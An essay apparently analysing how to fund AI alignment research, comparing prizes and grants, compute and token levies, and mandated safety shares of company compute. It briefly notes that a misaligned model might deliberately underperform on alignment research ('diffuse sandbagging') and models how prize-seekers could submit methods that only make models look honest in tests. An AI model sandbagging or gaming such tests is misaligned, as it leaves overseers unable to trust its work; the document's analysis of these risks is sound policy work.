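Much of the money for compute also goes to frontier companies, because they sell access to the best models. A donor who wants research to be independent of these companies may end up paying them. It might be cheaper for everyone if the companies gave researchers free access, since providing it costs a company less than the list price.

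Good reviewers are still scarce, so if the agents write ten times as many papers, the main result for the funder is a longer queue for review. A misaligned model might also do alignment research badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls this danger "diffuse sandbagging" and argues that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

### Paying for effort or for results

A funder can pay for research effort with a grant or for results with a prize. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared prizes, patents and research contracts, and the choice among them depends on who knows the research's cost, value and chance of success. If the funder knows as much as the researchers, it can sign contracts with the best teams and stop when enough of them are working on the problem. If the researchers know more about their costs and chances, a prize lets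 them decide whether to try, although too many may try and duplicate each other's work. The funder still needs to know the result's value to set the prize. If only the inventor knows that value, a patent works better because the reward depends on what buyers will pay. *Prizes vs Patents*, an online guide to this literature, also concludes that the best mechanism depends on what the sponsor knows.

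Patents suit alignment research badly. Buyers would pay only for their own share of the benefit, and everyone is less safe if a careless developer decides that a licence costs too much. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) studied government rewards that put an invention straight into the public domain. These rewards avoid monopoly pricing, but the information needed to set them is hard to get, especially for alignment research, because estimates of its value differ wildly.

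*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) explains why a funder can't set a reward by covering researchers' costs instead of estimating the value of their work. A researcher's accounts show what they spent, which may be much more than the work required. If the funder reimburses everything, a researcher could "go to the beach under the guise of attending research conferences". Laboratories also share equipment and staff across many projects, so even an honest researcher may not know what a single project cost.

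A reward for success has to cover failures too. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a prize P attracts researchers only if

p × P ≥ c

Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of drug development, where fewer than one in five attempts succeeds, so the reward for a successful drug must be at least five times the average cost of an attempt. Researchers must also trust the funder to pay, which usually means that a court must be able to verify the result, even if both sides privately know that the work was good.

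They also criticise models like Wright's for assuming that everyone knows how to produce the knowledge a funder wants, when sometimes only one person has the idea. A funder can offer a prize for a better test of whether a model is lying, because it already knows it wants one, but it cannot write prize rules for an idea that nobody has had. Alignment research needs both solutions to known problems and new ideas, so a funder who relied only on prizes with fixed targets would miss some of the best work.

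Kremer and Williams (2010) note in *Incentivizing Innovation* that prizes have spurred research but have typically rewarded demonstrations rather than products that people can use on a large scale. They suggest making the reward depend on a market test, as in a $1.5 billion pilot scheme for a pneumococcus vaccine. This could work for some alignment tools, since wide use by developers is decent evidence that a tool is useful to them. But developers can easily see that a safety test is cheap and convenient, and they may choose it for that reason even if it misses the most dangerous behaviour.

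### A prize that pays for the wrong result

Suppose a funder offers $30 million to any team that finds a way to stop models from deceiving the people who oversee them. An honest attempt costs $4 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing a method that works. Such a method always passes the judges' tests. A team can instead spend $1 million on a method that only makes models look honest in tests like these. It doesn't work, but it has a 30% chance of passing. The expected profits, in millions of dollars, are

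honest attempt: 0.2 × 30 − 4 = 2

false method: 0.3 × 30 − 1 = 8

So the false method is four times as profitable. Offering a larger prize does not help. With a $60 million prize, the expected profit is $8 million for the honest attempt and $17 million for the false method, because each extra dollar of prize money adds 20 cents to the honest team's expected profit and 30 cents to the other team's. If one team of each kind enters, the funder should expect 60% of its payments to go to the false method. If nine teams try false methods for every honest one, that share rises to 93%.

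Better tests help. With the $30 million prize, an honest attempt is more profitable than submitting a false method once the judges accept fewer than one in ten false methods. For some alignment problems, nobody knows how to build a test that good.

A team could adjust its method until it passed every test the team had, and sincerely but wrongly believe that the method worked. If a company then trusted the method and released a model it would otherwise have held back, the loss could be far larger than the prize.

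The funder could instead give five honest teams $4 million each. It would spend $20 million and get one working method on average, though it might not know which team's method worked. The teams would have less reason to fool the judges, because their pay would no longer depend on passing the test. But they might work less hard, or exaggerate their results to win the next grant. The funder would also need some expertise to pick honest, competent teams.

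### Four kinds of output

Mathematical results are the easiest to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, regardless of who wrote it or how many earlier attempts failed. The risk is that the theorem is about the wrong thing. A proof that a training method never produces a deceptive model gives little assurance if it relies on an assumption that real models violate. But a funder who has chosen the right statement to prove can safely pay on delivery.

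Benchmarks and tools come next. The funder can run them and see whether anyone else does. It is harder to know whether a good score means a model is aligned, and benchmarks also become outdated as models improve. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. A one-off payment may therefore buy a benchmark that is useful for only a year, unless someone also pays for its upkeep.

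An empirical finding is a claim such as "this training method reduced deception in that model". Another team can repeat the experiment if it has the model, the data and enough compute. If the model is unreleased, only the company that owns it can do so. Even a successful repeat is weak evidence about the next model, so a funder who pays for a finding may want to set money aside to test it again later.

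Claims that a model is safe are the hardest to buy, because they cover everything the model might do, including in situations that nobody has tried. After reading Anthropic's internal report, METR could offer only a best guess. A funder can reasonably pay evaluators for their time and for access to the model, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what they find. A bonus for concluding that the model is safe would give evaluators an incentive to reach that conclusion.

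The outputs that are easiest to check may not be the most important. Six of the top ten areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey were evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The experts may be right to favour these, but areas ranked higher if they promised measurable progress within two years, which favours evaluations over slower efforts to understand how models work. A funder who pays only for results would have the same bias.

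### Five tests for a funding arrangement

| Feature | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success is hard to verify | Can someone independent tell whether the work succeeded before the funder pays for success? | A bonus for declaring a model safe |
| Results can advance capability | Is the work still worth buying if it also helps people build more capable models? | A subsidy for anything a company calls safety research |
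| The work needs frontier models and compute | Do researchers get the access they need as well as money? | A large grant to study a model that its owner will not share |
| The deadline is unknown | Will the money arrive soon enough to be useful if AI advances quickly? | A fund that takes four years to set up |
| People are scarce and AI does more of the work | Can researchers move money between salaries and compute, and is there someone to check the results? | A budget for thousands of AI agents and no reviewers |

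## Levies on chips, compute and AI use

A compute levy is a charge on AI chips, computing power or the use of AI models. Like any tax, it avoids free riding. It can also make dangerous development more expensive. American politicians and researchers proposed many AI taxes in 2026, but almost none would fund alignment research.

### Four things to tax

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets out the choices a legislature has to make. The tax base is what the government taxes. The taxpayer legally owes the tax, and the remitter sends it to the government. With a sales tax, for instance, the shopper owes the tax and the shop remits it. Incidence is who bears the cost after prices adjust. If an AI company that owes a levy raises its prices, its customers bear part of the cost.

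Chip sales are the simplest base for a levy. The seller or importer adds a percentage to the invoice and remits it, and few companies sell advanced AI chips, so tax officials would have few accounts to check. The cost falls first on data-centre owners and then, to some extent, on everyone who rents compute from them. A chip levy does not cover chips that companies already own. It also charges a weather service as much per chip as a company training a frontier model.

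A levy on data-centre compute covers old chips as well as new ones. The operator would add a percentage to each customer's bill, but this would miss the computing a company does in its own data centre, because there is no bill. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) tries to close this gap. It would tax operators' gross receipts (all their sales, before expenses) at a low single-digit rate. For the biggest operators, perhaps those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, officials would also calculate a minimum for receipts by adding a typical profit to the cost of wages, rent, electricity and part of the cost of buildings and equipment. The operator would pay tax on the minimum or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

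Training runs are the tax base most closely tied to the danger. A government could charge for each calculation a company performs to train a model, and cloud providers can already see whether a customer is training a model or running one. However, Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that this base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A company might then pay less tax for a more dangerous model.

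A government could also tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that AI companies bill customers for. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the bill. Because AI companies could misreport how many tokens they sold, the cloud provider that runs the model would check. It would first try to verify the count from the outside. If that failed, it would assume the average usage for that kind of model, and it would inspect the model's inner workings only as a last resort. The tax rate would have to vary because the same sentence can take a different number of tokens in another language or on another company's model.

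A token tax leaves a large gap because it mainly covers the use of finished models. A company that spent a year training a dangerous model but sold nothing would owe no tax.

Revenue from a levy on any of these bases goes into the general budget unless the law reserves it for a stated purpose. A research council or another body then has to spend it on grants and salaries.

### What a 1% levy would raise

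The Senate staff expect hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. If they didn't cut back in response, a 1% levy on that spending would raise

1% × $700 billion = $7 billion

*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, uses Goldman Sachs's lower estimate of $581 billion for a few American hyperscalers. One percent of that is $5.8 billion, which is still nearly three times the roughly $2 billion that donors and governments may spend on AI safety in 2026.

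Either sum is more than the field could spend well. $7 billion would be almost $12 million for each of the 600 technical staff in the 2025 count. Even a levy of 0.3%, which would raise about $2.1 billion, would double current funding.

The choice of base matters as much as the rate. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a model data centre that costs $1 billion and takes in $220 million a year. If this year's $700 billion bought data centres like that one, they would take in $154 billion a year. A 1% levy on their receipts would raise only about $1.5 billion a year, but it would do so for as long as the centres stayed in business, and would raise more as companies built others. A levy on construction raises more at once but little after the building boom ends, possibly just when researchers have hired people in reliance on the money.

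### Raising money and slowing development

Gordon and Patel argue that the two aims of an AI tax, slowing AI down and raising money, conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

Suppose each percentage point of levy cut data-centre spending by 1% of its original level. (Nobody knows the real response.) With a levy at rate t, the revenue would be t × (1 − t) × $700 billion:

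| Levy | Fall in spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | $2.1 billion |
| 1% | 1% | $6.9 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $175 billion |
| 90% | 90% | $63 billion |
| 100% | 100% | $0 |

A government that wanted to pay for research would choose a levy near the top of the table, which would barely slow anyone. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, a buyer facing a 0.3% levy could wait about three days for the price to fall enough to offset it. A government that wanted to halve the build-out would need the 50% levy, and would collect almost 90 times what donors and governments now spend on safety. If it stopped the build-out altogether, the levy would raise nothing for research.

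The two aims also require different information. To pay for research, the government needs to know roughly what the research costs. To set a corrective tax, it needs to know how much harm one more unit of the activity does to other people, because the tax should equal that harm. For frontier training, nobody knows that harm to within a factor of a thousand. Developers also disagree about the risk, and Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) which found that taxes fall short when they do.

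A levy meant to raise money should have a broad, steady base, such as all data-centre receipts. If the aim is to discourage dangerous development, the levy should instead apply to training the most capable models and exempt uses such as hospital software that reads scans.

Gan's model bears on whether a levy should fall on training or on customers. In it, a regulator can take compute for safety research from either customers or capability research, and tries to achieve a given reduction in risk with the least harm to customers. Slowing capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when that research ends. If customers can use all of the freed compute, taking compute from them now harms them less in the baseline case. When capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute, taking it from that research harms customers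 less. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, a levy on training looks better than a levy on tokens, although Gan didn't model a tax.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Even a levy that slows companies down might not make them safer, because safety research also needs compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this as a race between several companies to build an AI system. Each company buys compute at the going price and splits it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, and better safety lowers the chance of a disaster that wipes out the winner's prize and hurts everyone.

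Write P for the compute a company spends on performance and S for the compute it spends on safety. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × P^β

s = A × S^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how fast results grow with compute. If α is 0.5, doubling the result takes four times the compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety, s, is measured as odds, so s = 3 means three-to-one odds, or a 75% chance, that the company causes no disaster.

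Now multiply both kinds of compute by c. Performance changes by a factor of c^β, so safety changes by a factor of

c^α / c^(θβ) = c^(α − θβ)

Cheaper compute lets companies buy more of everything, so c is above 1. Safety then rises only if α is greater than θβ, meaning safety gains more from the extra safety compute than it loses from the extra performance. A levy makes compute more expensive and pushes c below 1, so it improves safety only if θβ is greater than α.

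Suppose α = β = 0.5 and a levy makes companies cut all their compute by 10%. If θ is 2, the exponent is −0.5 and the odds of safety improve by about 5%. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 and the odds get about 3% worse. So the levy helps if capable systems are very hard to make safe and hurts otherwise.

Real companies wouldn't necessarily cut both kinds of compute in proportion. Jensen and colleagues let the companies in their model choose, solved numerically for their best strategies, and found the same condition when the companies were identical. They checked this result for many combinations of numbers but did not prove it. They also offer little evidence about which case we are in. They cite a 2022 experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but harmlessness in that sense is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

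The model also leaves out how the government spends the revenue, which probably matters more for a small levy. In the bad case above, a levy that cut compute by 1% would worsen the odds of safety by about 0.25%. If the revenue paid for published research that raised A by 0.25% for every company, it would cancel the damage, provided companies didn't respond by doing less safety work themselves. That seems a small improvement to expect from several billion dollars of research, though nobody has measured the research's effect on A.

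When companies pay different prices, the effect on safety depends on how large the difference is. In the model, a very large subsidy to one company makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it has room to be careful. A modest subsidy can make the race less safe, since the companies left behind may neglect safety to catch up. A levy with exemptions works like a subsidy to whoever escapes it, so exempting smaller developers could backfire. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is a promising way to improve safety, and suggests discounts for companies that pass a safety audit. Such discounts would be better, but only if the audit could distinguish a safe model from a weak one.

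### What the 2026 proposals would pay for

The longest list of options is *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American university policy group. Ten of the options apply to data centres, two to chips, three to data, ten to AI companies and their products, and four to automation. The other five are general tax reforms. Ramzanali recommends none in particular. The aims in the summary are to raise revenue, make companies pay a fair share, cover the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check concentrated power; they do not include funding safety research.

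Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, is another October review of the options. In August, Patel and Gordon had argued that Congress should tax income from capital more effectively instead of singling out AI.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Representative Greg Casar's bill for a token tax. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* compares the bill with Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund that would own part of the AI industry.

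| Proposal | What it would tax | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | AI tokens | Housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies, once, in shares | Payments to Americans, or whatever Congress decides |
| Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff | Data centres' receipts | Undecided, but with priority for people whom AI's economic effects harm |
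| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens that consumers buy | Replacing lost tax revenue and easing other economic harm |
| Faivre and Cen | Several options | Oversight of AI, compensation, or changing companies' behaviour |
| Jones | AI chips | Safety research |

Only Jones names safety research as the purpose of a levy, and only as a question. Gan reports that Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research, on the last page of a 2025 paper about how much to spend on it. Jones doesn't work out a rate or say who would collect the tax.

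Faivre and Cen come next closest. They want revenue for standards, incident reporting, audits and tools for evaluating models, and work on those tools overlaps with alignment research. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A 1% levy on data-centre spending would raise 700 times that amount.

They also point out that a levy might become law sooner than a safety regulation, because the US Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. This matters if the research has a deadline.

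### Albrecht's objection

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks these levies are a mistake. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he relies on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that governments should tax what people finally consume, not what companies use to make it. Suppose a drug company can find a new medicine with $10 million of compute or $11 million of laboratory work. A 20% tax on compute would make the company choose laboratory work, which would waste $1 million and raise no revenue. A tax on the finished medicine wouldn't affect that choice.

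A compute tax could do widespread damage because compute goes into so many products. Albrecht cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht adds that data centres are capital, which economists have other reasons not to tax, and that compute may benefit third parties, in which case governments should perhaps subsidise it. The tax would also be hard to define, because companies would relabel their compute to avoid a tax on "AI compute", while a tax on all compute would cover unrelated uses such as video games.

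How bad this is depends on the rate, because the waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate. Albrecht uses this against high taxes, but it also works in favour of low ones. With the same response as in the earlier table, the waste is

½ × t² × $700 billion

At 30% this comes to about $32 billion. At 0.3% it comes to about $3 million, and the levy raises $2.1 billion. Legal and tax accounting fees would probably be more than that $3 million. The calculation leaves out any benefits of compute to third parties, but these would have to be very large to change the answer for a levy this small.

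Another of Albrecht's points, that a compute tax wouldn't raise enough money, is about replacing people's wages. Alignment research is far cheaper.

A government could also avoid most of the objection by taxing only final use. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood argue for distinguishing final AI services from productive investment, and Irwin and colleagues exempt sales to businesses for the same reason. Albrecht replies that a token tax with such an exemption is just a sales tax on AI services. That may be true, but the revenue could still fund alignment research.

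Other critics dispute the economics. According to TaxProf Blog, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced robots and AI undermine the usual case against taxing capital, because that case assumes that machines make workers more productive. Albrecht answers that the usual case still holds until robots have completely taken over. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts that a compute tax is inefficient but defends it as a way to avoid ruin. That argument supports a temporary emergency tax for when AI has destroyed so many jobs that other taxes can't keep the government solvent, but it does little to support a permanent research levy.

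Albrecht could still ask why research needs a special tax. The United States could take $2 billion for alignment research from its ordinary budget, and economists would generally prefer that. The best answer is that Congress hasn't provided the money, and a levy would give researchers an income that didn't depend on an annual vote.

### Moving abroad

Albrecht expects a tax in the United States alone to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity is cheap and taxes are low. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, predicts the same for investment.

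In the Cato Institute's model, a data centre makes a pretax profit of $33 million a year on receipts of $220 million. A 3% tax on receipts would take $6.6 million, or a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of the profit, that would leave the owner with nothing. A 1% levy would take $2.2 million, about 7% of the profit.

But existing taxes on the same data centre would take only 24% of its profit in Charlotte, North Carolina. The tax difference between the two places is eight times the cost of a 1% levy, and owners who choose locations mainly on tax would already have left Santa Clara. A 1% levy might change where some companies build next, but it is unlikely to make them leave existing data centres. Bayesian Investor adds that data centres take years to move, and that some have to stay close to their users to answer quickly.

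A government can also collect the tax where people use AI, as Irwin and colleagues propose, so that a company gains nothing by serving the same customers from abroad, though it could still move its training abroad. The Senate staff have a plan for data centres in space but have not settled how to treat foreign data centres that serve Americans.

### Two levies that already fund research

Britain used to ask gambling companies for voluntary contributions to research and treatment. In April 2025 it replaced these with a compulsory levy, which the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* describes. Online operators pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly stakes minus winnings. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and bingo halls 0.2%. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money.

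The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20%, or about £24 million, to research, mostly through the national research funder UKRI. The industry has no say in how the government spends the money, according to the Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy* reports that the levy has helped set up a national research centre. It is too early to know whether the research is any good.

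Britain started consulting on the levy in October 2023, and the first payments were due in October 2025, even though it already had a regulator that knew every company involved. An AI levy would probably take at least as long, and a two-year wait could halve the value of some alignment research.

Australia's farm levies are much older. Alsop (2025), in *Budget shows GRDC resources to surpass $1B*, reports that grain growers pay about 1% of the value of most crops as they leave the farm. The government matches the levy up to 0.5% of the harvest's three-year average value. Both go to the Grains Research and Development Corporation, which expected to have A$1.027 billion in 2025–26, including reserves from earlier years. In a statement that the Rural Research and Development Corporations published, Australia's agriculture minister credits the wider system with real productivity gains over 35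 years, though the minister and the corporations have an obvious interest in saying so.

The government matching is worth copying. The study in the earlier example cost 100 and was worth 75 to five AI companies together and 40 to the public, so the companies would not pay for it themselves. If a levy took 67 from the companies and the government added 33, as in the Australian scheme when it pays the full match, the companies would have a net gain of 8 and the public 7.

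Copying the rest of the farm levy model would be riskier. AgriFutures Australia's *About Your Rice Levy* explains that each farm industry decides how to divide its levy among research, marketing and protection against pests. That makes sense for farmers, who want better wheat, but AI companies with the same choice would probably favour their own products.

Earmarking a levy for research also doesn't guarantee that total research funding will rise by the amount collected. Australia's earmarking rule is about as strong as one could be, since the law requires the government to pay out amounts equal to the levies it collects (Australian Government, 2025). But even a rule like this doesn't stop a government from cutting other research funding. If an AI levy raised $500 million for alignment research and the government then cut its existing grants by $300 million, researchers would gain only $200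 million.

The revenue also rises and falls with the industry rather than with the needs of research. A boom in data centres could bring in more than the field can absorb, and a crash could force laboratories to close while the models already in use remained as dangerous as before. A reserve like the grain corporation's would help in both cases, provided politicians did not divert the money.

The wording of the earmark also affects how much money reaches research. Britain reserves its whole gambling levy for work on gambling harm, but only a fifth of it goes to research. A government could legally spend most of a levy for "AI safety" on school lessons about chatbots.

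## Requiring AI companies to spend a set share on safety

A government could require each frontier company to spend a minimum share of its research budget, or of its compute, on safety. Unlike with a levy, nobody would have to find researchers, set up a new fund or negotiate access to models, because the company would pay for the work and do it with its own staff and best models. But the company would also choose the projects, and it would probably favour ones it had reason to do anyway.

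### Why no company goes first

Nothing stops a company from adopting a high safety share on its own. The compute would have to come from customers, which costs revenue, or from capability research, which costs time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the cost of lost time in a race between three companies. Each puts half of its compute into capability research, and all three take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they avoid one, a single company wins a large commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds. Company 1's chance of winning is

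p₁ = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

where each T is the number of months a company takes. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month's delay lowers a company's odds against each rival by about 7%.

If one company moved half of its capability compute into safety research and its rivals did not, it would arrive after about 22 months instead of 18, and its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 27%. It would also have slowed only one of the three sources of danger, and its rivals would share the benefit. If all three companies did so together, their chances of winning would not change.

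Gan also models how the rivals respond. When one company cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. When the same limit applies to all three, the probability falls to 6%.

This explains why a company won't slow down alone, which is a slightly different question from why it won't raise its safety share. The model holds every company's safety share at 5% and assigns no value to serving customers, so we can't use it to estimate how much a company would lose by moving compute from customers to safety research. A company could probably raise its safety share by a few points this way without too great a loss.

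A law that binds everyone solves the problem of going first, but companies may respond by racing harder. Gan tried imposing higher safety shares on all three:

| Required safety share | Compute the companies then put into capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

The extra safety research makes moving fast less dangerous, so the companies move faster. In the last row they leave nothing for customers, which no real company could do for long, so the model probably overestimates the response. Still, a safety floor looks much more effective when combined with a limit on capability research. With a 25% safety share and the limit that would be best for the three companies as a group, the probability falls to about 4%.

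All of these are scenario numbers, not estimates. Nobody has measured the 75%, which comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published that set of tentative proposals in August 2026.

### A third, a fifth or a quarter

In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That category is so broad that a company could meet the target with work on biased hiring software and never study whether its models deceive people.

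OpenAI made a narrower promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team to do the work. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, the amount would stay fixed as the company grew. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the pledged amount would be 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

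The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for compute, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI later told US senators that it was keeping the commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which was about superintelligence. But OpenAI had never published how much compute it started with, what would count as safety work or how much it had used, so outsiders could not check whether it had kept the commitment.

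Neither of the two prominent plans of autumn 2026 sets a share. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) confirms that the standards are voluntary. Gan adds that the accord sets no penalties and does not require the companies to slow down. A company needs some staff to run the controls, but it could sign the accord and still cut its alignment research.

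In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The main measures are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. They do not include a minimum share of spending for safety. Amodei has argued for using the time gained by slowing development for safety research, but a company that had to wait 90 days could use that time for something else.

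*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes that companies commit now to devoting 25% of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. ptd gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 169. A company may find this kind of commitment easier to accept because the cost arrives later and falls on its rivals too. The 25% figure is less convincing. ptd takes it from nuclear plants, where 20–30% of the capital cost often goes to safety, but that money mostly buys equipment that engineers already know how to build, while alignment researchers are still looking for methods that work.

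Nobody has derived the shares of a third, a fifth or a quarter from an estimate of what the research is worth. Those estimates vary so widely that a round number that a legislature can adjust may be the best available. The design therefore has to work with the share set at several levels.

### Publishing instead of classifying

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed design. It would require each frontier company to devote minimum shares of its compute to serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and to safety research (perhaps 25%). That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so the companies in Gan's model could not respond to the safety minimum by racing harder.

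The safety floor would start at about 5% of compute, low enough that little harm would be done if companies wasted all of it on capability research. The regulator would adjust the rules until the required work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor to about 25%.

A company could meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. If it used the compute itself, it would have to publish the results of everything it ran. It would also have to publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask independent auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and be told to make sure that any capability progress was published.

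Publication is meant to spare the regulator from deciding what counts as safety research. That decision would be hard because companies know far more about their projects than any official does, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. Checking whether a company has published its research is much easier.

Requiring publication also reduces what a company gains by cheating. A training trick might cost $10 million of compute to discover and be worth $30 million to a company that kept it secret, mainly because customers would leave its rivals. If the company published the trick, its rivals could use it too, customers would stay where they are, and the trick might be worth only $4 million. A company hoping to find such a trick would therefore use its private compute rather than its safety quota.

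But a company can still prefer capability work even when it has to publish the results. The law obliges it to use its safety compute on something, so it spends the $10 million either way. If the published trick is worth $4 million to the company and a good study of deception is worth $1 million, it will prefer the trick. Publication removes most of the reward for hiding capability work in the quota but adds no reward for good safety work.

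The AI Futures Project does allow for some leakage. In forecasting its plan's effects, it assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research, which would double the 5% the companies had left for that research.

In theory, openness could do much more. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model the companies would slow down to the pace that suits them best as a group. Real publication would fall well short of this because a delay of a few months gives the discoverer a head start, private research lets the race resume, and foreign rivals can read the papers too. A rule that covers a quarter of a company's compute should therefore make cheating less profitable, but it is unlikely to end the race.

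The main drawback of the design is that companies may keep their most relevant systems out of it. If a safety team has to publish its code, its managers won't want it to use the code and algorithms behind the company's best model. The team may have to work with an older or simplified model and hope that the results carry over. This could remove much of the reason for having companies do the work, because the main advantage of research inside a frontier company is access to the frontier model.

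The AI Futures Project is unsure how much openness is best and offers an alternative it considers competitive. Companies could keep the work private while auditors verified that it was safety research and estimated how much the company would gain from any capability findings. The regulator would then adjust the floor for those gains. This would let researchers study the real system, but it would bring back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring publication by default, with a small audited allowance for experiments that only make sense on the company's best model.

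### Who gives up the compute

You estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, based on its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Five percent of that is $2 billion, about as much as all donors and governments may spend on AI safety in 2026. Twenty-five percent is $10 billion, and the compute it buys would be unavailable to other users.

Gan's other model, first posted in October 2026, is about whether the compute for more safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research. It starts with a single company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research with the least loss to customers.

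A company that meets the requirement by cutting capability research avoids hurting its customers now, but it takes longer to reach its research goal and free up the compute used for that research. How much this delay hurts customers depends on how much of the freed compute they can use.

After the company reaches its goal, safety research keeps its 5% of the compute, so customers could get as much as 95%. Their share could also stay at the current 45% if the company built its data centres for training and can't easily use them for anything else. The break-even point is 63.5%. If customers will get more than that, they benefit a lot from the company finishing early, and they lose less by giving up compute now than by waiting longer. If they will get less, a delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up some compute too.

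In Gan's main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Accepting that loss lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research too would lower it by less than one further percentage point. If the limit on lost service were three times as high, though, cutting capability research would harm customers less than cutting their service further, however much compute they could use later, because they would already have so little left that each further cut would hurt.

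These are also scenario numbers, which Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's worked example. The reasoning behind the break-even point is more useful than its exact value. A legislature that only sets a minimum share for safety lets the company decide where the money comes from, and a company in a race will usually protect its capability research from cuts.

The two designs also differ on timing. In Gan's model, it is better to spend relatively more on safety early, because early knowledge reduces all later danger. The AI Futures Project would start at 5% and raise the share over time, because it wants to find the loopholes while they do little harm. Both aims can be met if the trial period comes first and the required share reaches its full level before AI automates most research, which is a reason to start the trial soon.

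### Relabelling

Any law that does not rely on publication needs a definition of safety research, and companies will stretch that definition, as firms have done to claim research tax credits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a frontier company might use 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 19% for customers and the rest for safeguards or leave it idle. If the other research counted as safety, the company could meet a 5% floor by relabeling 1/64 of its capability work. A 25% floor would require relabeling about a third of that work, which an auditor should be able to notice.

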